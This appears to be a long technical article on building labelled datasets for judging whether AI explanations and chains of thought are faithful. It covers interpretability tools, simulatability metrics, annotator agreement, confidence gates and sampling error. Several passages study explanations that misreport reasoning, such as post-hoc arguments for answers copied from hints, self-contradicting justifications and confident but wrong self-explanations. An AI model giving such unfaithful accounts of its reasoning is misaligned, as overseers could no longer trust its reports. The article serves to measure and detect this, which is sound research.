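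A run of this size costs about $3,300 in Opus fees, or $1.90 per investigation: $0.96 for the experiments, $0.75 for the five judge readings and $0.20 for screening. If the Gemma run cost the usual amount, each claim in the final set cost about $2.55, compared with $0.74 for each unfiltered claim. These figures exclude the cost of running Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues think one judge reading would probably have been enough, which would save about $0.60 per investigation. They also report that a cheaper investigator, Qwen3.5-397B, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

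### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the final set to test three interpretability tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in words, token by token. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into features, each with a short description. A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, could consult one tool up to five times, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The table shows the AUROC for the Gemma claims.

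| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls or showing more tokens made no difference for Opus. The predictors could not edit the prompt or the model's internal activity, because that would have been close to running the experiment that produced the label. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score without running that experiment.

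The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, because the tool mostly pushed it towards predicting no effect. The tool's descriptions almost never presented one thing as the cause of another. A judge found the relevant cause stated explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims.

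Because of this pattern, the tool's effect on plain accuracy depends on the share of true claims in the set. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the tool lowers Opus's accuracy from 73.5 to 72 per cent. If only a quarter of the claims were true, accuracy calculated from the same figures would rise from about 74 to 76.5 per cent, and the tool would appear to help. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of true claims.

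The tools also did not help on all 4,433 unfiltered claims, where scores were a few points lower overall, so the filters did not cause the null result. Karvonen and colleagues say the filters did not cause their other main result either, but the filters did change it slightly. That result compares two Qwen models, trained to judge claims about their own behaviour, with Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. The trained models were statistically tied with Opus on the filtered claims but led by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUROC on the unfiltered ones, and both leads were statistically significant. Their advantage was concentrated in claims with vague mechanisms, which the concreteness filter removes.

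### Normalized Simulatability Gain

CHIVE's claims leave open how to score an explanation that a model writes about itself. Mayne and colleagues do this with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy on edited inputs without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. Then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made predictions worse. The division avoids penalising a predictor that already does well without the explanation and so has fewer errors to remove.

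Mayne and colleagues took real records from seven datasets, such as those of patients with and without heart disease, and turned them into text. Rather than write an edited version of each record, they used another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoids medically impossible patients. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records and averaged the results over five predictor models. For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent, so its NSG was 10.8/29.6, or 36.5 per cent. NSG for the other models was lower, down to 11.0 per cent.

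They call these results a positive case for faithfulness, but much of the gain doesn't require a model to report on itself. In a further test, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models, and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Across the five families, the replacement explanations kept 88 to 95 per cent of the gain.

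Mayne and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and it may be. Borrowed explanations may also be fairly accurate, since two models can easily give similar weight to chest pain. But the average difference is too small to justify labelling a model's own explanation as more faithful than a borrowed one.

Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often predict that the answer will change when they have no explanation. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35.4 per cent of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and the explanations reduced this to 18.2 per cent. An explanation might produce some of that reduction just by making the model sound unlikely to change its answer.

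The averages also hide bad explanations. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of −30.4 per cent on these dilemmas.

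Cases like GPT-5.2's are not yet reliable enough to label as unfaithful, because each of the 18 models answered each question only once. A model whose answer varies between samples can contradict its explanation by chance. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by sampling two models repeatedly. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8 per cent. One response per question is enough for an average over thousands of cases, but a label on a single explanation needs repeated responses, as in CHIVE.

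### The ranking depends on the observer

An explanation's score also depends on which model judges it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared a weaker and a stronger judge model on yes/no questions. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. The weaker judge usually gained most when the edit replaced a key term with a related one, while for the stronger judge, changing a word such as "all" to "some" was among the edits with the largest gains.

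NSG still depends on the predictor, despite its division. Calculated from the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report, it is about 33 to 36 per cent for the three weaker predictors and 23 to 24 per cent for the two stronger ones, though the stronger ones judged fewer cases. The ranking of the 18 models was fairly similar across predictors, with a concordance of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

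The choice of simulator (the model acting as the observer) can change which of two explanations helps more, as well as the size of the gain, so it matters even to a builder who needs only their order. Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigators' reports as examples. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, then predicted whether new claims were true. The untrained models' explanations helped none of them. Because the trained models' explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, they helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest. If a builder paired a trained model's explanation with an untrained one's and labelled the more helpful one as more faithful, the label would depend on the simulator.

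The same two explanations of the same model can rank differently for different observers. Suppose one explanation points to the right prediction 70 per cent of the time and every observer follows it, while the other is so vague that observers ignore it. Following the first explanation raises the accuracy of an observer who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time, so it ranks above the vague one. It lowers the accuracy of an observer who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, so for that observer it ranks below the vague one.

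Simulators may also make little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. Simulators that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, presumably because they tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little for three of the four simulators but more for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

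In one test, a classifier had to use biographies to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained "dentist" with terms like "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Ph.D." and "Professor", which it counted as evidence against the class. Both had the same average score, 0.712. Replacing the class names with labels such as Class_0 forces the simulator to use the explanation, but it creates another shortcut. The highest score then went to an explanation that only matched each label to its class, with no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and using several simulators.

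Among edits written by a language model, Hase and Potts keep only those where the simulator and the model under study disagree about the correct answer, so the simulator can't succeed just by answering the question itself. This selection ties the test set to one simulator. On these edits, access to the chain of thought improved the simulator's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on each of two datasets before training, and by 2.4 and 3 points afterwards. Training raised their headline score by 35 points on planted hints but only 2 points on these more general edits, although the two scores use different measures.

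A builder can reduce the observer's influence by asking a narrower question. Chen and colleagues asked readers whether the explanation implied an answer to the edited question, rather than which behaviour was most likely. Readers had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and could use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. With CHIVE's data, a reader would decide whether an explanation implies that renaming the parameters matters, and the builder would compare that judgement with the measured change of 83 points.

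Answering the narrower question still requires judgement. On the yes/no questions, people agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-4 agreed with people about as well, at 0.49. The narrower question also produces fewer labels, because many explanations imply nothing about a given edit. People could infer an answer to only 53 to 59 per cent of the edited questions, even though language models had written them to be relevant to the explanations.

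## Labels from people and from model judges

A reader with some general knowledge can work out what an explanation implies about an edited question. The reader can't judge its faithfulness the same way, because they see the input, the output and the explanation but not the computation that connects them. Unless the builder supplies other evidence, people and model judges will therefore tend to label how plausible the explanation is.

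If loan officers were asked whether a bank's model refused an applicant because of her short credit history or her postcode, nearly all would choose credit history, whichever factor the model had used. Reading an explanation can still reveal some failures, such as a sum that doesn't lead to the answer given. But a chain of thought with no visible flaws could be a faithful account of the model's reasoning or a well-written argument for an answer the model copied from a hint.

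### How FaithCoT-Bench labels chains of thought

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, accept that nobody can observe the model's reasoning and use visible signs of unfaithfulness as a substitute. They took 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, and collected chains of thought from four models. The annotators looked for eight signs, in two groups:

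- Post-hoc reasoning, where the model builds an argument for an answer it has already chosen. The signs are dwelling on the chosen option, barely analysing the others, revising earlier conclusions to fit the answer, and claiming confidence without support.
- Spurious reasoning chains, where the steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. The signs are skipped steps, unexplained reversals, weak or irrelevant justifications, and steps that are mostly incoherent.

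Under the annotators' instruction sheet, a chain with factual or logical errors still counts as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's reasoning.

Two experts in language-model reasoning did the labelling in three rounds:

1. Each annotator labelled every chain alone and recorded a confidence level. The instruction sheet allows three labels: faithful, unfaithful and uncertain. For an unfaithful chain, the annotator also named the reason and the steps responsible.
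2. The two discussed every case with low confidence or conflicting labels, and tried to persuade each other. They also worked out the eight signs at this stage, from patterns in the chains they were labelling.
3. They checked each other's labels against the finished list and discarded any case they could not resolve.

Shen and colleagues report 1,183 labelled chains, 389 of them unfaithful. Four models answering 378 questions could have produced 1,512 chains. The 329 missing chains include invalid outputs as well as discarded cases, so that figure doesn't show how many cases the annotators failed to resolve.

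The signs are better evidence about an argument's quality than about its faithfulness. Skipped steps are the most common sign, found in about a quarter of the unfaithful cases. But if a model skipped a step in reaching its conclusion and its written chain skips the same step, the chain is an accurate report. A chain that focuses on one option may also be accurate, because the model may have considered only that option.

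Some published examples show how much the annotators had to infer. In one, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. According to the chain, the word comes from Greek and means deep sleep, so it never stood for a phrase. The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but a reversal is hard to find in the text. In another, the recorded reason is that the chain "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". That may be true, but a reader can't confirm it without running the model again.

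Wrong answers may also have influenced the labels. The annotators called 52 per cent of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, against 23 per cent of those with right answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) later analysed the released data in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and found that 69 per cent of the unfaithful labels were on chains with wrong answers. Models may well invent more when they don't know the answer, but readers also look harder for flaws in an argument whose conclusion is wrong.

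Labels made by reading the chain favour methods that also read it. Shen and colleagues tested a model judge that reads the whole chain, and its agreement with the human labels on Llama's logic answers was 0.46 on Cohen's kappa. Two metrics that damage the chain agreed much less with the labels, with Adding Mistakes at 0.12 and Early Answering below chance at −0.11. The judge and the annotators both read the text, and the published judging prompt describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness. The judge's higher agreement shows that it can reproduce the annotators' reading, but is much weaker evidence that it is better at detecting what produced the answer.

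Shen and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the signs match the model's actual decision process. Until someone answers it, the labels are best treated as expert opinion about the text.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Shen and colleagues' two annotators reached high final agreement, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But this was measured after the annotators had discussed their differences and dropped the cases they couldn't settle. A builder who wants to know whether other people could reproduce the labels needs the agreement from the first round, or from two new annotators working alone.

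Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Krippendorff's α does a similar job for any number of them:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is how often two annotators disagree about the same item, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree if the same labels were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives a score of 0.

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) provides data for a worked example, although its labels are for customer-service conversations rather than explanations. Three annotators compared 150 pairs of conversations and chose the better one in each pair on a stated criterion, such as friendliness. They were unanimous on 77 pairs and split two to one on 73. In a split, two of the three possible comparisons between annotators are disagreements, so the observed disagreement Dₒ is 73/150 × 2/3, or 0.324. With two equally common answers, the expected disagreement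 Dₑ is 0.5, so α is 1 − 0.324/0.5, or about 0.35.

That looks poor, but it doesn't tell us how many of the labels are wrong. Suppose each annotator is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators then disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which gives

α = 1 − 4a(1 − a) = (2a − 1)²

An α of 0.35 corresponds to annotators who are each right about 80 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 89 per cent of the time.

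The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes. If the loan officers all choose credit history over postcode, their α is 1, even when the bank's model uses only the postcode. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when judging faithfulness, because a plausible explanation misleads most readers in the same direction. A high α therefore shows only that the annotators are applying the same standard, though a low α is still a good reason to distrust individual labels.

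### Keeping the labels that annotators are sure of

One remedy for doubtful labels is to keep only the confident ones. No study described here has measured its effect on labels for explanations. The evidence comes from studies that label other things, mostly properties that a reader can see in the text, so it probably overstates how well the method would work for explanations.

In PADMÉ, each annotator marked every choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. All three were certain on 41 of the 150 pairs, and agreement (α) was 0.545 on those pairs, compared with 0.270 on the other 109. Annotators therefore agreed more when all three were certain, but keeping only those pairs would discard nearly three-quarters of the set. Even among the 41 pairs, an α of 0.545 implies that there were about 14 on which one annotator was certain of the opposite answer to the other two.

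Annotators also differ in how readily they say they are certain. Of the six combinations of two annotators who judged the same pairs, the one in which both were most often certain (37 of 75 pairs) had the lowest overall agreement (56 per cent). A single cut-off on stated confidence would give these two annotators more influence over the set than their agreement justifies.

Chang and colleagues created each pair in their dataset by running a customer-service agent twice on the same task, with instructions to perform at different levels on one criterion. The instructions determined which conversation was labelled better. Two small language models then compared the conversations without seeing the instructions, and the researchers kept the pair only if both models preferred the one labelled better. The researchers used the annotators to check this filter and did not use the annotators' confidence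 to build the dataset.

| Stage | Pairs left | Label matches the human majority (%) | Annotators' own α | Mean confidence (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 150 | 73.3 | 0.350 | 1.49 |
| After one model judge | 114 | 84.2 | 0.369 | 1.49 |
| After both | 104 | 84.6 | 0.383 | 1.51 |

The filter removed 24 of the 40 labels that the majority disputed, along with 22 that the majority supported. Nearly all the benefit came from the first judge. The second judge removed ten more pairs, but the majority had supported the label in eight of them.

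The judges mainly removed pairs in which the agent had not followed its instructions visibly enough. Annotators' mean confidence hardly changed after filtering, so the filter did not select the pairs they felt sure of. Chang and colleagues add that the judges discard pairs on which the annotators split, but the α figures give this little support. They imply that about 46 per cent of the surviving pairs still had a dissenter, against 49 per cent before filtering.

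The filter removed more pairs when the criterion was less visible. It kept 84 per cent of the friendliness pairs, whose labels matched the majority 90 per cent of the time before filtering. It kept 52 per cent of the pairs for clarity of communication, and agreement with the majority rose from 62 to 81 per cent.

A filter like this would be risky for explanation pairs, because a judge can see friendliness in a transcript but can't see the postcode's effect on the bank's model in an explanation. Suppose a builder's pairs from edited models are all labelled correctly, but in half of them the less faithful explanation is the more plausible one. A judge who reads only the text will veto that half. The remaining pairs are all labelled correctly, but a metric that measures only plausibility will get a perfect score on them.

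### Comparing explanations directly

Judges can score each explanation separately, or compare two and say which is more faithful. Scoring separately requires a judge to apply the same scale to every item, and a small drift in the scale can reverse the order of two similar items.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, measured the difference between two ways of judging replies to people asking for personal advice. Two model judges, Gemma and Qwen, assessed how closely each reply's approach matched that of a human-written reply, for instance whether it comforted or challenged the reader. In one version, the judges scored the replies separately. In the other, they compared each reply with the human one in both orders, and Kumar and colleagues averaged the results.

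Over 300 situations with six replies each, the two judges agreed on which of two replies was closer in 88 per cent of cases when they compared the replies directly, and in 75 per cent when they scored each reply separately. The correlation between their preferences was 0.71 with direct comparison and 0.36 with separate scores. Some of this improvement may come from averaging two readings, which reduces noise whatever question the judges are asked, but a second judge is still more likely to confirm a label from a direct comparison.

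Confirmation by a second model doesn't establish accuracy. On a different task, ranking advice by quality, the same two judges each matched the majority of human raters on only 72 to 73 per cent of pairs.

Selecting the items that one judge rates most highly makes the problem worse, because some of those ratings are high by mistake. Kumar and colleagues had Gemma pick the best of 64 replies to each situation and had Qwen score the same picks. The improvement in quality was 56 per cent as large on Qwen's scores as on Gemma's, and the improvement in closeness to the human approach was only 28 per cent as large. The gap grew as Gemma had more replies to choose from. A builder who searches a large candidate pool for the pairs that one judge separates most widely should expect that judge's scores to overstate the difference, and should estimate it with a judge who took no part in the selection.

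### Purity and coverage as the gate rises

Comparing model labels with expert labels shows what a confidence threshold does at each setting. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes this comparison for payment records. Each judge reads an untidy record such as "EXMPL MKT 17" and either picks the matching merchant from about 20 candidates, stating its confidence, or reports no match. A label counts only if both judges agree. If a judge's confidence is below the threshold, its pick becomes "no match".

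The test set has 2,000 records with expert labels. Purity is the share of accepted labels that match the experts, and these are the results when both judges picked the same merchant:

| Gate | Labels kept | Purity (%) | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,100 | 98.91 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 938 | 99.47 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 467 | 99.79 | 1 |

Each increase in the gate discards more correct labels for every wrong one it removes. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.86 discards 155 correct labels to remove 7 wrong ones, or about 22 for each. Raising it from 0.86 to 0.95 discards another 467 correct labels to remove 4 more wrong ones, or about 117 for each.

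Raising the confidence threshold made the "no match" labels less accurate. At a threshold of 0.80, 46 of 695 were wrong. Raising it to 0.86 added 64 "no match" labels, of which 40 were wrong because the judges had found a merchant but their confidence was below the threshold. Huang and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for "match" and "no match" labels.

It is easy to make the same mistake with explanations, by labelling a chain of thought unfaithful because a judge can't tell whether it relies on a hint, or faithful because an annotator finds no flaw in it. Under the published FaithCoT-Bench prompt, the model judge must answer "uncertain" if it cannot confidently identify any unfaithful behaviour. Taken literally, this rule would put every chain that looks sound in the uncertain category, which is arguably right when the text is the only evidence.

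No gate could remove the original 46 errors. Both judges made the same errors, and in 43 cases neither picked a merchant, so there was no stated confidence to filter on. Huang and colleagues' rule had accepted all 46, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have seen none of them. Both judges read the same candidates, much as two judges of an explanation read the same persuasive text.

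### Running a labelling round

Builders can help judges most by giving them evidence about the model's behaviour. In the loan case, the judge might learn that the model approves the application in 28 of 30 runs when the missed payment is removed, but still refuses it in all 30 when the postcode is changed. The judge then only has to decide which explanation fits these results, which a careful reader can do from the text and the evidence. The earlier warning about circularity still applies, because if judges see only the effects of deleting factors, their labels will favour metrics based on deletion.

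Judges should not see which method or model wrote each explanation, or which one the builder expects to do best. Chang and colleagues hid the agent's instructions from both the human annotators and the model judges and gave them the same material to read, which made the annotators a fair check on the filter.

Model judges should see each pair in both orders. Chang and colleagues randomised the order instead, and the better conversation came second in 511 of their 1,000 final pairs, so position can't have favoured one side much over the whole set. But randomising doesn't protect individual labels. A judge that always prefers whatever comes first would still approve about half the pairs by chance. If the builder asks about each pair in both orders and keeps only those where the judge picks the same item both times, all of that judge's labels are dropped. Human annotators may remember a pair,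 so it is better to show each order to different people.

Annotators also need a "cannot tell" option, separate from the option to rate the two explanations equally faithful. PADMÉ forced a choice but let annotators mark it as a guess, which works if the builder later treats guesses as missing labels. The number of undecided pairs is worth publishing because it shows how much of the candidate pool the judges could decide.

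Stated confidence is useful for ranking labels, but Huang and colleagues warn that it is not a calibrated probability. To estimate the error rate at a given confidence level, the builder has to check a random sample of accepted labels at that level in some other way, such as with new experiments on the model. If 60 checks find no errors, the error rate at that level is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A bound of 1 per cent takes about 300 checks without an error. If the builder can run such checks only on edited models, the bound applies only to judges' labels on those models, and the judges' labels on ordinary models could be considerably worse.

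## Setting a margin or a confidence threshold

Builders have to decide which comparisons are clear enough to keep, whether the labels come from experiments or from judges. They can require a minimum measured difference (a margin) or a minimum probability that the label is right (a confidence threshold), and a comparison can meet one requirement but not the other.

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant in 50 per cent of 5,000 runs, and in 45 per cent of another 5,000 after an auditor removes her missed payment. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1 point, so the missed payment almost certainly affects the model's decision. The 5-point difference would pass almost any confidence threshold but fall short of a 15-point margin.

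Suppose the auditor can run each version only four times. The model refuses all four times with the missed payment and twice without it. That 50-point drop would exceed most margins, but a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the model's true refusal rate were 75 per cent in both versions.

A margin therefore says little about confidence unless the builder also knows how many runs lie behind each comparison. A builder who needs a difference that is both large and certain can combine the rules, and keep a comparison only if

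measured difference − 1.645 × standard error > margin

This gives roughly 95 per cent confidence that the true difference exceeds the margin.

### Sampling error in a change of rate

If a behaviour's true rate is p before an edit and q after it, and the evaluator samples n responses to each version, the standard error of the measured change is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ]

If an edit truly moves a behaviour from 65 to 35 per cent, the true change is 30 points. This is the size of change stated in Karvonen and colleagues' claims, so it is the hardest case for their cut-offs of 50 and 15 points. The table uses a normal approximation to estimate how often chance alone would move the measured change past each cut-off.

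| Responses to each version | Standard error (points) | Measured change of 50 or more (%) | Measured change of 15 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 17 | 24 |
| 30 | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The approximation is slightly generous in small samples. Measured changes come in steps, and a change of exactly 50 points counts as passing, so an exact calculation for the upper cut-off gives about 25 per cent with 10 responses and 7 per cent with 30.

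With the 30 responses that Karvonen and colleagues use, passing the 50-point margin gives roughly 95 per cent confidence that the true change is at least 30 points. With 10 responses, the same margin would give much less confidence. To reduce the chance of error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, an evaluator would need about 62 responses to each version.

Most edits are easier cases. If the true change were 15 points, less than 1 per cent of samples of 30 responses would show a change of 50 points or more. Rates near 0 or 100 per cent also vary less between samples. For example, when the investigator renamed the parameters of randomNum, the standard error of the change was only about 7 points.

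Showing that an edit has no effect takes more data than showing that it has one. If a behaviour occurs in half of 30 responses both before and after an edit, the measured change is zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −25 to +25 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 190 responses to each version.

### Comparing two explanations by their predictions

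Labels on explanation pairs can be noisier still, because the builder also has to choose which edits to test. Suppose one explanation of a refusal lets an observer predict the effect of 80 per cent of all relevant edits, and another lets the observer predict 60 per cent. If the builder tests k edits and the predictions are independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√[ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)/k ] = 0.63/√k

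With 4 edits that is 32 points, and the measured order is wrong about a quarter of the time. With 50 edits it is 9 points, and the order is wrong about 1 per cent of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5 per cent takes about 27 edits. These estimates use a normal approximation that ignores ties.

With only 4 edits, an exact count gives the wrong order 15 per cent of the time and a tie 25 per cent of the time. A builder who dropped the ties would therefore get about one label in five wrong. This matters for anyone who reuses CHIVE's claims, because each investigation supplies at most four edits.

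Drawing more responses to the same 4 edits would measure each edit's effect more precisely, but the builder would still have only 4 edits on which to compare the explanations. Testing both explanations on the same edits helps, because an unusually hard edit then counts against both.

### Why the largest measured effects are too large

Builders usually try several edits and label the ones with the largest measured effects. These measurements overstate the true effects on average, because builders are more likely to pick an edit when measurement error makes its effect look larger. Suppose ten edits each truly change the refusal rate by 20 points, and builders measure each change independently with a standard error of 12 points. The largest of the ten measured changes will average about 38 points.

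How far to discount a large measurement depends on how much the true effects vary. If they are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the standard error is σ, then an edit with measured effect m has an expected true effect of

μ + (m − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

For example, suppose the true effects have a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 20. If an edit's measured effect is 60 points, its expected true effect is about 49 points if the auditor drew 30 responses to each version, but about 39 if she drew 10.

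The simplest remedy is to choose the edits with one set of responses and label them with another. In the ten-edit example, the winning edit would show an average change of 20 points in fresh responses, because the luck that put it first doesn't carry over. The unedited prompt needs fresh responses too. If the auditor compares all ten edits with the same 30 responses to the unedited prompt, and those happen to include more refusals than is typical, every edit will seem to reduce refusals more than it does.

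CHIVE's reproducibility filter also uses fresh responses, so some of the claims it removed may simply have had a lucky first sample.

### The best of many against the worst

Another way to get large differences is to generate many explanations of one output, score them all, and pair the best with the worst. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, did this to create training data. Their models judged whether hotel and product reviews were truthful or deceptive, then explained each verdict. For every verdict, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations and scored each by how far it shifts the model's odds towards its own answer:

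score(e) = log-odds of the answer given e − log-odds of the answer without e

A positive score means that the explanation supports the answer. For the hotel reviews, they drew eight pairs per verdict, each with one explanation from the top 10 per cent and one from the bottom 10 per cent, then dropped pairs in which both scores were positive or both negative. For the product reviews, they used the top and bottom 5 per cent and kept pairs with scores of the same sign, because many explanations of "deceptive" verdicts had low scores.

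The zero rule cut the number of pairs from a possible 7,680 (eight for each of the 960 hotel reviews in the training set) to between 2,796 and 4,083, depending on the model. Without such a rule, pairing best with worst always produces a pair, even if every candidate is bad. The highest-scoring explanation from one of the models, Mistral, averaged −2.1 on the hotel reviews, so even its best explanation usually made its own answer less likely. The order within a pair might still be right, but it would be a mistake to call the higher-scoring explanation "faithful".

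Choosing pairs from the extremes of the score range protects their labels against some of the noise in the scores. Zhao and Daumé computed the scores with three different prompt wordings and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) from about 0.27 to 0.56, depending on the model and the wordings. They consider the scores relatively robust. At a correlation of 0.27, however, a change of wording would reverse the order of about 37 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. If the scores are roughly normal, it would reverse only about 14 per cent of pairs with one score from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth.

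But the gap between the best and worst scores is a poor guide to whether the candidates really differ. If ten candidates were equally faithful and their scores differed only by chance, the best and worst would still be about 3.1 standard errors apart on average. A gap that size would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if the two explanations had been chosen in advance. A builder should rescore the chosen pair with fresh samples, as with edits, or compare its gap with the gap expected by chance among that many candidates.

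Zhao and Daumé say that consistency with the answer is only a necessary condition for faithfulness. For example, a notice that blames a made-up bankruptcy is consistent with a refusal but doesn't give the real reason for it. They found that training on the pairs made a model's explanations more useful to a second model learning to imitate it. The second model's F1 score rose by 1.5 to 9.7 points compared with learning from the explanations of models without this training. This suggests that the pairs carry some information about faithfulness on average, but Zhao and Daumé evaluated whole systems, not individual explanations. Training can work despite many wrong labels if the average is right, but in an evaluation set each wrong label penalises a metric that ranks the pair correctly.

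### When several metrics agree

If no single metric is reliable enough to supply labels, a builder might keep only the pairs that several metrics rank the same way. Suppose three metrics each rank 75 per cent of pairs correctly and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.75³, or 42.2 per cent, of pairs and all three are wrong on 0.25³, or 1.6 per cent. They therefore agree on about 44 per cent of pairs, and the shared ranking is correct for about 96 per cent of those.

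That improvement depends almost entirely on the metrics making their mistakes independently. In every row of the next table, each metric is still right on 75 per cent of pairs overall.

| How the metrics' mistakes are related | Pairs on which all three agree (%) | Agreed labels that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44 | 96 |
| Independent, but half the pairs are easy (95% right) and half hard (55% right) | 56 | 92 |
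| Two of the metrics always give the same verdict | 63 | 90 |
| A shared flaw misleads all three on a tenth of pairs, otherwise independent | 63 | 83 |
| All three always give the same verdict | 100 | 75 |

The metrics agree on the same share of pairs in the third and fourth rows, but the labels in the fourth are wrong nearly twice as often. A builder can't tell these cases apart by counting agreements. In the second row, the rule also raises the share of easy pairs from half of the candidate pool to 77 per cent of the pairs kept.

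Faithfulness metrics are likely to share flaws because so many of them delete or replace part of the input or the explanation and measure how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, both give the model an incomplete loan application. If the model reacts to the gaps themselves, both metrics can favour the wrong explanation. Every metric used to produce the labels would also score perfectly against them.

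Two metrics can disagree without either being wrong. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, many chains of thought that fail the usual hint test count as faithful under other metrics, more than half of them in some models. For example, a chain can fail the hint test but pass a deletion metric because the answer depends on its text. An evaluation set built from cases where metrics agree leaves out these chains, even though the choice of metric matters most for them.

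### Whether gains on one metric carry over to others

If several metrics measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests this with a framework called FaithMATE. For each question, FaithMATE samples several chains of thought from a model, scores them with one metric and keeps the best and the worst. It then trains the model either to reproduce the best chains or to prefer them to the worst, and scores the trained model with the other metrics. The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic.

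Training on one of the four metrics that damage the chain of thought (Early Answering, Filler Tokens, Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing) improved another of the four in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If training moved the other metrics up or down at random, about 36 of the 72 cases would show an improvement.

The strongest conflict was between Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing. Training on Adding Mistakes lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because sensitivity to changes in the chain raises the Adding Mistakes score but lowers the Paraphrasing score. Training can make a model more sensitive to every change, including harmless ones.

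The experimenters merged one copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on Early Answering with another trained on Filler Tokens. The merged model scored higher than the original on Early Answering (0.376 versus 0.121), Filler Tokens (0.380 versus 0.155) and Adding Mistakes (0.226 versus 0.097). Its Paraphrasing score, which should be close to 0, moved from −0.022 to −0.040. A builder who relied on the first three metrics would see a large improvement on all of them.

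FaithMATE also includes a metric called parametric faithfulness, which tests whether the answer changes after the model unlearns the knowledge behind one step of the chain. Training on this metric improved the text-damaging metrics and CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training on a text-damaging metric improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases.

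These results are some evidence that the two kinds of metric have something in common, though it needn't be faithfulness. Training also raised the models' accuracy on the science questions in every configuration, and a model that becomes more confident in its answers has more confidence to lose when someone damages its chain. The paper measures only how far the metrics agree under training and doesn't claim that any of them is valid. The metrics are too closely related for a builder to treat them as independent evidence, but they still differ enough that one can't replace another.

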